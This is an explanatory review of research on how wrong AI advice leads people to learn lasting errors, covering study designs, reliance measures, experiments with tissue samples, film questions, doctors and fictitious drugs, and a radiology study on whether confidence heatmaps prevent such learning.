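# Learning errors from faulty AI advice, and when explanations prevent it

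## What false learning is and how it is measured

False learning is a lasting change for the worse in what a person believes or can do unaided, caused by wrong advice from an AI system or a wrong explanation of that advice. Suppose a volunteer on an insect survey uses an app to identify insects from photographs. She photographs a hoverfly, a harmless fly with the black and yellow bands of a wasp, and the app labels it a wasp. She accepts the label, looks at the picture again to see what makes the insect a wasp, and decides it is the bands. The next day, working without the app, she records a dozen banded hoverflies as wasps without finding out that she is wrong.

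The same can happen whenever someone takes AI advice (an answer, classification, outline or recommendation) but makes the final decision themselves. This is most worrying with a low-performing AI, one that in a large share of cases gives advice that is wrong or clearly worse than a competent user's own work. Designers have hoped that showing an explanation next to the advice would protect the user. Explanations did prevent false learning in a 2023 experiment with radiologists, but in other studies they made wrong advice more convincing.

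### Overreliance, lost skill and distrust

When the volunteer accepted "wasp", she overrelied on the AI, meaning that she followed wrong advice. Overreliance concerns a decision made with the advice in view, and it may have no lasting effect if she taps "accept" and never thinks about wasps again. Its usual suspected cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes two forms, in which a clinician either misses a problem because no alert appeared or drops a correct judgement because the system advised otherwise. Error detection, which means recognising that a particular piece of advice is wrong, can stop either form from turning into false learning. It helps even after the user has acted on the advice, since she can still reject the rule she drew from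 it.

Skill can also fade because the AI does the work, even if the AI makes no errors. Greengrass calls this "deskilling", and uses "never-skilling" for a capability that never forms and "mis-skilling" for erroneous AI output entering a clinician's later reasoning. Mis-skilling is the closest established term to false learning, and *AI In Dental Education* lists repeatedly reproducing AI errors in independent reasoning as one of its signs. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people practised fractions with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar and then worked on three more problems alone. Those who had practised with GPT-5 persisted less and performed worse on these problems. People who are used to being given solutions may simply give up sooner, which is a real harm but doesn't give them false beliefs about fractions.

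Distrust also differs from false learning. A user who has caught two of the app's mistakes may start to reject its correct labels too, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Her results with the app get worse, but her knowledge of insects does not change. Trust is also a poor measure of behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an action, and note that people sometimes follow an adviser they do not trust.

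### Pre-test, assisted phase, post-test

To detect false learning, researchers have to test people after the AI is taken away. In the standard design, participants do the task alone (the pre-test), work through a series of cases with the AI, then do the task alone again on new cases (the post-test). A control group goes through the same stages without AI. In *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), for example, people classified six photographs of buildings alone, twelve with support and six more alone. There were four groups of 40 people.

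Suppose volunteers correctly name 60% of insects before using an identification app, 85% while using it, and 55% afterwards without it. Comparing only the first two scores would show a 25-point gain, but the volunteers now do 5 points worse on their own than they did at the start. The harm is that 5-point decline, since most of the 30-point drop from 85% to 55% comes from losing the app's help. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) stresses that worse performance after people lose a useful tool does not by itself show that using the tool harmed them.

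Even the 5 points need a comparison, since people also change without AI. They practise, tire and forget, and the second batch of photographs may be harder. If the control group rises from 60% to 65%, the app users have ended up 10 points below where practice alone would have taken them:

$$(55 - 60) - (65 - 60) = -10$$

If the control group instead drops from 60% to 50%, the same formula gives +5, which means the app helped. In a real study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), everyone got faster at logic puzzles between the first and last unaided phases. People with cheap access to AI help gained 1.32 correct items per minute, but people with no AI gained 1.95, though the evidence for that difference is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). Without the no-AI group, the gain of 1.32 would have looked like a success. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*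 (2025) followed people for four weeks and found that AI raised their accuracy while they used it, but that their unaided accuracy straight afterwards fell from week to week. The cause of that decline remains open because, as Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, nobody in the comparison went through the same weeks without AI.

The conclusions a study can support also depend on what the control group does. Trattner imagines a later test on which people score 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after no extra practice. The AI users have learned something, but no more than they would have learned by working alone. Similarly, AI users who score below people who practised unaided may simply have learned less. To claim that users got worse, a researcher also needs pre-test scores on items of comparable difficulty.

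None of this shows that *wrong* advice is to blame. To test that, one can compare users who received wrong advice with users who received right advice, or look at which items people now miss. For example, if 20 of 100 test photographs show hoverflies, the insects on which the app errs, the volunteers might get 12 of those 20 and 48 of the other 80 right before using the app, then 2 of the 20 and 53 of the 80 afterwards. Their total falls only from 60 to 55 because a gain of 5 on the other photographs partly offsets a loss of 10 on hoverflies. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues re-examine an experiment by Vicente and colleagues (2025) that shows a similar pattern. It involved 86 medical students and a simulated AI that was mostly accurate but always wrong on one class of difficult cases. Once the AI was gone, its former users erred on 26% of cases in that class, against 1% in the control group.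 On cases outside the AI's pattern of error, they did slightly better than the control group, with an error rate of about 0% against 2%. The published significance tests treat each student's many answers as independent, so the precision is doubtful, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Trattner adds two conditions for calling a result learning. The post-test must use new items, or it may only measure memory for particular answers, and it should come after a delay (7 to 14 days, for example), or it may measure an effect that fades within the day. Many experiments don't wait long enough. A classroom study of mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025) closely resembles the invented example: unrestricted access to a chatbot raised practice scores by 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered scores on an unaided exam by 0.054. But the exam came minutes after the practice. When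 Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with corrections for the small number of classrooms, the exam effect had a 95% interval from −0.124 to 0.015, so a loss is possible but not established.

### Why reliance ratios do not measure learning

Most experiments on AI advice stop before any post-test and measure reliance. The common measures come from Schemmer and colleagues, who ask each participant to answer alone, then show the advice, then let the participant revise. Without that initial answer, nobody could tell whether a user followed the AI or merely agreed with it. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that right advice corrects:

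$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{initially wrong answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all initially wrong answers that met right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that the user keeps against wrong advice:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{initially right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all initially right answers that met wrong advice}}$$

A low RAIR means underreliance, and a low RSR means overreliance in the strict sense that users gave up a right answer they already had. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews. Without explanations, participants accepted right advice in 30% of the cases where their first answer was wrong, and rejected wrong advice in 72% of the cases where their first answer was right. The two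 measures should be read together because a change in the interface can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed similar examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, because people became more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

Both ratios are good measures of how a user responds to advice on a single item while it is on the screen, but they don't measure learning. A user with an RSR of zero may have forgotten every wrong answer by the next morning, and one with a perfect RSR may have kept her answers out of stubbornness and learned nothing. Schemmer and colleagues also leave out every case in which the AI's advice matches the user's first answer, because it is impossible to tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. So if a volunteer half suspects that a hoverfly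 is a wasp and the app confirms it, neither ratio counts the case, even though the confirmation may well turn her suspicion into a general rule.

### Wrong and unsure, wrong and certain

Both the pre-test and the post-test should measure confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two volunteers misidentify the same hoverfly as a wasp, one 55% sure and the other 95% sure. Both get the same accuracy score, but the first may well ask a colleague, while the second will teach the rule to the next recruit. False learning can even leave accuracy unchanged, if people make the same errors as before but no longer doubt them.

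Trattner recommends asking for the probability that the chosen answer is correct and scoring it with the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. The unsure volunteer scores 0.55² ≈ 0.30 and the certain one 0.95² ≈ 0.90. The score combines how often people are right with how well they know whether they are right, so accuracy must be reported too. Many studies use a rating scale instead. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, asked for confidence on a seven-point scale. Such ratings can show confidence rising or falling, but as Trattner warns, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 does not turn them into probabilities, and they cannot show on their own that someone is overconfident.

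### Kinds of explanation, and four ways to combine them with advice

In this field, an explanation is anything shown with the advice to explain why the AI gave it. A global explanation describes how the system works in general. A local explanation concerns a single output, such as the label on a photograph, and most experiments on advice use local ones. The most common type marks the features that most influenced the output, such as with a heatmap over an image or highlighted words in a hotel review. Others present similar past examples, show what would have to change for the output to change (a counterfactual), or display how uncertain the model is about each part of its answer. Language models can also write explanations in ordinary prose.

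A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, while a plausible one sounds right to the reader. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Greengrass observes that an opaque system produces its explanation as a separate output, which may misdescribe the computation and needs checking too. For one condition of *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain, in under 50 words, why a review was genuine or why it was deceptive, so the prompt already contained the verdict. Text made that way can be sensible, but it justifies a given verdict rather than recording how a classifier reached it. Readers seldom make this distinction. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible long-form explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

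Spitzer and colleagues call an explanation incorrect when its reasoning does not fit the class that the AI named, regardless of the true class. The advice and the explanation can therefore each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The table illustrates each combination with the hoverfly, and its last column shows how many earlier works Spitzer and colleagues placed under each.

| Advice | Explanation | What the app shows for a hoverfly | Earlier works |
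| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | "Hoverfly: it has one pair of wings." | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | "Hoverfly: it has black and yellow bands." | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | "Wasp: wasps have two pairs of wings." | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | "Wasp: it has black and yellow bands." | 4 |

Suppose an app mistakes a banded fly for a wasp. If it explains that wasps have two pairs of wings, the user can reject the advice by counting the insect's wings. If it instead explains that the insect has black and yellow bands, it gives her the false rule that banded insects are wasps, which she would otherwise have had to infer. But if the bands did drive the app's output, this second explanation is also faithful, and it reveals the error to an entomologist, who knows that many flies have bands.

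"Hoverfly: it has black and yellow bands" is an awkward case because the label is correct but the reason is faulty, since wasps have the same bands. Spitzer and colleagues later tested this combination of correct advice and faulty explanation with photographs of buildings. A volunteer who checks the label against a field guide will find it correct and may not check the reason. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. The volunteer identifies this photograph correctly, but then records the next wasp she sees as a hoverfly because it has black and yellow bands.

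## How wrong advice becomes a wrong belief

The volunteer came to believe that banded insects are wasps in steps. The app labelled the insect a wasp before she had formed her own view. Since she already had an answer, she looked at the insect less closely. She then acted on the label by recording a wasp and backing away from the flower. Nothing stung her, which is what she would expect after keeping her distance from a wasp, so she had no reason to doubt the app. She would have had to stay close to find out that hoverflies can't sting.

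The evidence for these steps comes from several experiments that each cover part of the sequence. Participants saw an answer or a label without an explanation, so the results show what wrong advice can do by itself, but not whether an explanation would have helped or made things worse.

### An answer in place of "I don't know"

People who are unsure can decline to answer, and those who admit ignorance may still look up the answer later. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always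 give a wrong answer. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could consult it. Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. When it appeared on the screen automatically, they declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

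People with AI also did much worse. With no money at stake, they got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Their mean confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 75.9, compared with 29.6 without AI, though only one of the five experiments measured confidence. Participants also rated their confidence on questions they declined to answer, which lowers the average for the group without AI. But even if all of those ratings were zero, this group's mean confidence in the answers it gave would be about 36, still less than half of 75.9.

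The same experiment shows roughly where the errors came from. Without AI, people declined 17% of the questions, got 28% right and got 55% wrong. With AI, they declined 1%, got 10% right and got 89% wrong. Filling gaps in people's knowledge could not have lowered the share of right answers by 18 points, so people must also have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Marcoccia and colleagues find this striking because people usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's.

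Lack of effort explains only part of the gap between people with and without AI, at least at the modest sums tested. The original participants may have had little reason to try, since they earned a flat £0.30 and copying an answer is easier than working one out. The researchers therefore paid some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question, those with access to the AI consulted it less often. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, and they declined 8% of questions instead of 2%. People without AI who faced the same stakes still got 27% right and declined 41%.

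These experiments measured acceptance and confidence only at the time. The researchers did not retest participants without the AI, and participants may soon have forgotten the answers they had accepted. The accuracy figures also don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that their model would get wrong. (More capable models, such as GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest one correctly.) The experiments do show that people who are unsure of an answer can become confident in a wrong one when an AI gives it to them.

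### Less checking as the advice continues

The film questions were hard to check from memory, but in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants could check every piece of advice by looking at a picture. Each picture showed a fictitious tissue sample of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells was positive for an invented disease and one with more light cells was negative. The other half learned the reverse. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not apply the rule.

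A simulated AI then labelled 60 samples as positive or negative. It labelled 50 correctly but was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells. None of those ten appeared in the first ten trials, because the researchers wanted people to see the AI succeed before it failed. Its high overall accuracy gave people a reason to stop checking its labels, including the ones that were always wrong.

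These samples were not difficult for people working alone, who misclassified 6% of them during this phase of the second of the three experiments, which had 199 participants. People with AI misclassified 35%. Both groups made almost no errors on every other kind of sample. In the third experiment, people first classified samples alone and got 7% of the critical kind wrong. When they then worked with the AI, they got 37% wrong, so even recent practice without the AI did not protect them.

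The order of the errors suggests that people checked less over time. In both experiments, AI users made more mistakes on the last five critical samples than on the first five, although the samples had not become harder. Vicente and Matute propose that people monitored the samples less as they got used to the AI, perhaps because they were tired or trusted it more. A coloured label is also much easier to take in than a grid of 2,500 cells. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which used the same task, errors among unwarned users rose again in two of three experiments. In the other, with 198 people, errors did not clearly change from block to block. Nobody tracked where participants were looking, so reduced checking remains an inference from their mistakes.

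The role of trust is less clear. In the first two experiments of 2023, the people who followed the most wrong labels also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate, but they gave those ratings afterwards. Trust may have made them follow the AI, or they may have rated it highly because they had followed it and never noticed its errors. The correlation disappeared in the third experiment.

### Acting on a false label

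Many decisions change what a person sees next, whereas labeling a tissue sample does not change how it looks. A doctor who withholds a drug, for example, will never learn whether the patient would have recovered with it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) designed two experiments around this problem in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*.

The analysis covered 105 doctors in the first experiment and 118 in the second, all recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They averaged 13 and 11 years of experience, respectively. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, all with the same invented disease. The instructions said that an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug that had not yet been proven effective. There were 30 patients with each label. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately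 learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels were false, since a patient's chance of recovery did not depend on them. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. After the last patient, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each label from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

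The correct rating follows from a simple measure of cause and effect, called contingency or Δp, which *When Success Is Not Enough* (2020) defines as the probability of an outcome with the supposed cause minus its probability without the cause:

$$\Delta p = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no drug})$$

This gives 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 in the first experiment, or a rating of 50 for both labels. In the second it gives 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, so the right rating was zero for everyone.

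In the first experiment, the doctors treated 89.3% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 55.7% of those labeled "lowly sensitive", and rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 and 51, respectively. In the second, they treated 78.3% and 36.8%, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, although it had no effect. The doctors' attitudes towards AI and their views of this AI's reliability had no detectable effect on how often they gave the drug in the first experiment. The researchers did not measure these attitudes and views in the second.

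One can work out what an average doctor saw from the treatment rates. For the "highly sensitive" patients in the first experiment, the expected number of recoveries is:

$$30 \times (0.893 \times 0.70 + 0.107 \times 0.20) \approx 19.4$$

The table gives the corresponding numbers for each label, out of 30 patients.

| Experiment and label | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated and recovered | All recoveries | Mean rating | Correct rating |
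| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, highly sensitive | 26.8 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, lowly sensitive | 16.7 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 14.4 | 51 | 50 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 23.5 | 16.4 | 4.6 | 21.0 | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, lowly sensitive | 11.0 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 21.0 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, but only about 14 of the others. The doctors produced this difference themselves by giving a useful drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, but a doctor who compared the totals would think that the AI had sorted the patients correctly. Outside the laboratory, the loss of about five recoveries would also be a harm, because the untreated patients would have responded to the drug just as well.

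In the second experiment, 21 patients recovered under each label, so the totals cannot have misled anyone. But about 16 "highly sensitive" patients took the drug and then recovered, compared with about 8 of the others. Anyone who judged the drug by counting these cases would conclude that it worked, and that it worked better for patients the AI had called highly sensitive. To see that the drug did nothing, a doctor had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, 70% of whom also recovered. The average doctor left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which gave little basis for comparison.

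### Causal illusion

Psychologists call the belief that an ineffective treatment works a causal illusion. It tends to arise when people use the treatment often and recovery is common anyway, since the two then coincide many times by chance. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (2024) sets out one explanation, which is that people judge a cause by how strongly they associate it with the outcome in memory, without asking whether there is a better way to tell, such as comparing recovery rates with and without the treatment.

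On that account, people should do better if they pay more attention to cases without the treatment. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (2024) describes a workshop that led adolescents into a false causal belief and then taught them to pay attention to such cases. In a later task they developed weaker illusions, apparently in part because they used the supposed cause less often and so saw what happened without it.

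The doctors' ratings only partly fit this explanation. A doctor who ignored the untreated patients and took the recovery rate among treated ones as the drug's effectiveness would give a rating of 70. The average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to that. But the recovery rate among treated patients was also 70% under the other label, where the doctors gave much lower ratings. Either they went by the number of coincidences instead of the rate, or they believed the label regardless of what they had seen.

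An earlier study helps to separate these possibilities. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) ran almost the same task with 99 internet users and then with 170 psychology students, without attributing the labels to an AI in the instructions. They randomly gave participants a tight or an ample budget for the drug, though even the tight budget could pay for every patient.

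When the drug worked, people on a tight budget saved doses mainly by withholding them from patients with the less promising label. They then rated the drug as less effective for those patients than people with ample budgets did. A statistical analysis attributed this difference to the number of doses they had given, and the experiment with the ineffective drug produced a similar result. The 2025 study assigned budgets at random, so participants' beliefs could not have determined who had to economise. This makes it better evidence than the doctors' answers. Doctors who gave the drug to more "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it higher for them, but they may have treated more of these patients because they already thought the drug was working.

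Prior information can have this effect even without labels. In *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* (2015), people read how often earlier patients had recovered, either with another fictitious drug or without it, before making their own choices. Such information can bias those choices in a way that leads people to believe, wrongly, that the drug works.

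A false label can lower someone's opinion of a treatment by changing how often they use it, but people can also keep believing the label when their own choices have done little to distort the evidence. In the 2025 experiment with the effective drug, people with an ample budget gave it to both groups of patients at similar rates, so they saw similar outcomes under both labels. They still rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients.

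The doctors made the same mistakes as the lay participants. But these experiments don't show that people believe AI more readily than other authorities, because none compared a label from an AI with the same label from a colleague. The AI's advice gave participants a false classification before they saw any evidence.

### When deferring to the AI is reasonable

Vinas and colleagues concede that the doctors may have had good reasons to defer to the AI. The disease was invented, so the doctors had no prior knowledge of it. They also had no patient histories, and the instructions did not say whether the AI had been validated, so many probably assumed it had. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which usually protects patients. The researchers reply that even if it was sensible to follow the labels when choosing whom to treat, the doctors'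 final ratings should have reflected the recoveries they had seen.

That reply is stronger for some of the ratings than for others. In the first experiment, the average doctor gave the drug to about 27 patients under one label and 17 under the other. With so few patients, the difference between the two recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. After sixty patients, a doctor could not rule out that the drug worked somewhat better for one group, and a doctor who began with some trust in the AI could reasonably have kept believing that it did.

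The belief that the useless drug worked is much harder to defend. The average doctor in the second experiment saw about 23 treated and 7 untreated "highly sensitive" patients, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. The standard error of that comparison is about 20 points, so a rating of 67.6 is more than three standard errors above the difference of zero that the doctor saw. Trust in the AI could justify some optimism about the drug, but not a rating that high.

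The ratings are also limited as evidence of false learning. The doctors gave them immediately after the last patient, and the researchers had no earlier ratings for comparison. The doctors also did not go on to treat new patients who had no labels. They ended the session with a false belief despite having the evidence to correct it, but it is unknown whether they would have carried that belief into later work.

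### Errors that remain without the AI

The tissue-sample experiments did test people without the AI. In the second experiment of 2023, participants classified 25 more samples alone. Those who had previously used the AI got 18% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 5% of those who had never had it. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Vicente and Matute knew of no earlier study that had tested whether people inherit an AI's bias in this way, so theirs is an early demonstration of false learning.

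People also extended the error to samples the AI had never advised them on. Some of these samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule did not determine their category. In the second experiment, former AI users put 58% of them into the category that the AI had wrongly assigned to the critical samples, compared with 43% in the other group. In the third experiment, the figures were 74% and 53%.

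This suggests that people had learned something more general than a set of answers. They may have moved the dividing line, so that 40% dark cells was now enough for a positive result. That would explain the errors on the critical samples and the bias on the evenly mixed ones. It would also explain why people made few errors (2% and 5%) on samples with 30% dark cells, which were still on the correct side of the new line. The participants had shown in practice that they knew the right rule, so they would have had to change it to fit the AI's answers.

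Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues raise a similar possibility about another diagnosis experiment, in which accuracy alone could not show whether people had become better at telling cases apart or had only changed how readily they gave one of the answers. The distinction may matter little to someone who goes on to classify samples wrongly, but it matters for correcting the error, because changing how readily someone gives an answer may be easier than teaching them to see a difference.

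A less worrying explanation is that people needed time to return to careful work after relying on the AI. If so, their errors should have faded as they worked alone. In the third experiment they did not fade over 40 samples, and slow adjustment would not obviously push people towards the AI's category on evenly mixed samples. But in the second experiment the error rate fell from 35% to 18% after the AI was gone, so some of the errors were probably simple copying that stopped with the advice. The two experiments suggest different answers about how large that part was.

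The effect has held up. In the last of the 2026 experiments, people who had used the AI without any warning that AI can err got 24% of the critical samples wrong when they later worked alone. The error rate was 15% among users whom the researchers had warned beforehand and 6% among people who had never used the AI. The 86 medical students whose data Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues re-examined made the same kind of error. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) extends the finding beyond medical tasks, reporting that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves in a range of domains.

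How long such errors last is much less certain. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 of an influence "in the long term", but their participants took the unaided test in the same session, right after working with the AI. The participants were students and online volunteers whose mistakes could not harm real patients, and they were not retested after being told which answers had been wrong. A single correction might have been enough to undo the error.

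Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to keep people from learning them. In the third 2023 experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's advice. In the first 2026 experiment, users who had received no information about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%, but they still misclassified 19% of the critical samples once they were on their own. People can estimate how often an AI is wrong without knowing which of its labels to reject.

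## The radiology experiment in which explanations prevented false learning

An explanation that shows which parts of an AI's advice are doubtful could help users decide which of its answers to reject. Ellenrieder, Kallina and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Learning Through Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested this idea on radiologists who outlined brain tumours with help from an AI. After working with a low-performing AI that gave no explanations, radiologists outlined tumours less accurately on their own than they had before. Those who got similarly poor advice with explanations improved slightly on average.

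The paper won the best-paper award at the International Conference on Information Systems, ahead of more than 1,300 others, according to TU Darmstadt's *Evaluating Brain Tumours with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its first author, whose surname is now Jourdan, gives the methods and results in full in her doctoral thesis, *From Assistance to Empowerment* (Jourdan, 2024).

### Outlining tumours with four versions of the AI

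To outline a tumour on an MRI scan, a radiologist has to decide where the tumour ends and other tissue begins. This is hard because fluid called oedema collects around a growing brain tumour. On scans that are sensitive to water, the fluid appears as a large bright area that can hide a much smaller tumour inside it. The correct outline excludes the fluid. Two experienced radiologists recommended this task to the researchers because it is difficult, especially for novices, who therefore have the most room to improve.

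Outlining a tumour can also show smaller changes than a yes-or-no diagnosis can. When a doctor decides whether a patient has a lung disease, wrong advice either reverses her answer or leaves it unchanged. But an outline can be slightly too wide or miss one edge of the tumour, so wrong advice can make it only somewhat worse. Jourdan points out that similar radiology experiments had covered only right-or-wrong decisions, although much clinical work involves judgements of degree.

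In each round of the experiment, a radiologist outlined a tumour alone, then three similar tumours with the AI, and finally the tumour in the first scan again, without help. Everyone did three rounds, two on high-grade gliomas (highly malignant brain tumours) and one on low-grade gliomas. They could scroll through each scan in three directions but drew the outline on a single slice that the researchers had chosen. The AI's suggestion appeared over the scan as a semi-transparent layer that they could switch on and off.

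The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four versions of the AI. The high-performing versions were right about more than 90% of the tumour area, slightly better than usual clinical practice. The researchers reduced the accuracy of the low-performing versions to below 50%, so these missed large parts of the tumour and marked large areas of healthy tissue as tumour. At each level of performance, only one of the two versions gave explanations.

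Without explanations, the radiologist saw a single colour over everything the AI had classified as tumour. With explanations, the radiologist saw a heatmap in three colours. Red meant the AI was confident the tissue was tumour, green meant it was confident the tissue was healthy, and yellow meant it was not confident either way. A number above the scan gave the AI's average confidence across the area it had classified as tumour. Both are local explanations, since they concern one scan. They show how confident the AI was, but not the reasons for its classification, such as the brightness or shape of the tissue.

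Jourdan does not say whether a trained model produced these confidence values or the researchers set them when they built in the errors. This affects how far the result applies to other systems. If the yellow areas lay mostly where the AI was wrong, the heatmap was close to a map of its mistakes. But a system that was confident in its mistakes would colour them red.

### Measuring overlap and confidence

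The researchers scored the unaided outlines by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here A is the radiologist's outline and B is the correct one. IoU ranges from 0, when the outlines do not overlap, to 1, when they match perfectly. The scans and correct outlines came from BraTS 2020, a collection in which experienced neuroradiologists had approved the outline of every tumour.

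Suppose a tumour covers 1,000 pixels and a radiologist outlines 1,200 pixels, of which 800 are tumour. The tumour and her outline together cover 1,400 pixels, so her IoU is 800 divided by 1,400, or about 0.57. If she later outlines 1,100 pixels, of which 900 are tumour, her IoU is 900 divided by 1,200, or 0.75. Her change in IoU over the round is +0.18.

The radiologists also rated their confidence in each outline on a five-point scale from "not sure at all" to "extremely sure". The researchers treated changes in IoU and confidence as equally important signs of learning. They did not report how accurate the three assisted outlines were, so it is unknown how often the radiologists accepted wrong advice while it was on the screen. The results cover only their unassisted performance before and after the assistance.

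### What happened in each group

The table gives each group's average change from the first outline of a round to the last. Each *t* value is the average change divided by its standard error, so a value well above 2 or well below −2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

| AI | Explanations | Rounds | Change in IoU | *t* | Change in confidence | *t* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-performing | No | 33 | +0.14 | 6.57 | +0.61 | 6.27 |
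| High-performing | Yes | 30 | +0.27 | 9.25 | +1.30 | 9.50 |
| Low-performing | No | 30 | −0.22 | −8.88 | −1.10 | −7.94 |
| Low-performing | Yes | 33 | +0.08 | 4.74 | +0.27 | 2.50 |

The researchers had predicted that explanations would reduce the harm from the low-performing AI, but they had not expected a gain. In a direct comparison, radiologists who saw explanations with the low-performing AI ended 0.31 higher on IoU than those who used it without explanations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39). With the high-performing AI, the difference was 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22). Confidence followed the same pattern, with differences of 1.37 and 0.69 points.

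Jourdan also concludes that a low-performing AI with explanations led to the same learning as a high-performing AI without them, because the test found no significant difference between those groups. But the interval for that difference runs from 0.03 in favour of the low-performing AI to 0.14 in favour of the high-performing one. An advantage of 0.14 would equal the whole gain from the high-performing AI without explanations, so the difference could easily be large enough to matter, and the data do not support giving up accuracy to get explanations.

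Some of the printed statistics for the last row of the table cannot be right. The thesis gives standard deviations of 0.18 for the change in IoU and 0.11 for the change in confidence. With 33 rounds, these would produce *t* values of about 2.6 and 14, not the printed 4.74 and 2.50. The tests that compare all four groups fit the printed *t* values, which imply standard deviations of about 0.10 and 0.62. Jourdan also calls the rise in confidence marginally significant, with p = 0.09, but a *t* of 2.50 with 33 rounds corresponds to a p of about 0.02. These errors look like misprints and don't change the averages.

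Radiologists who had the low-performing AI without explanations became less accurate, and their confidence fell by more than a point on a five-point scale. The drop in confidence is surprising because, in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with wrong AI answers were far more confident than people without AI. Losing both accuracy and confidence is a milder harm than being wrong and certain, and it looks more like confusion about where tumours end than like a firm false belief.

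It is also unclear what exactly the radiologists learned. After wrong advice, their last outlines overlapped less with the correct ones, but the researchers do not report whether those outlines went wrong in the same way as the AI's. If the AI tended to include oedema, for example, the radiologists may have started to include it too, but the IoU scores would not identify that mistake. Vicente and Matute, by contrast, could show that their participants repeated the AI's own error on tissue samples.

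### How radiologists noticed errors

The radiologists thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. All the radiologists said they had taken the AI's advice into account, and those who had explanations could describe them correctly. Both versions of the high-performing AI got better ratings than the low-performing ones. So radiologists without explanations seem to have noticed that their AI was poor and still got worse, much like the participants in the tissue-sample experiments who knew that the AI made mistakes but repeated them.

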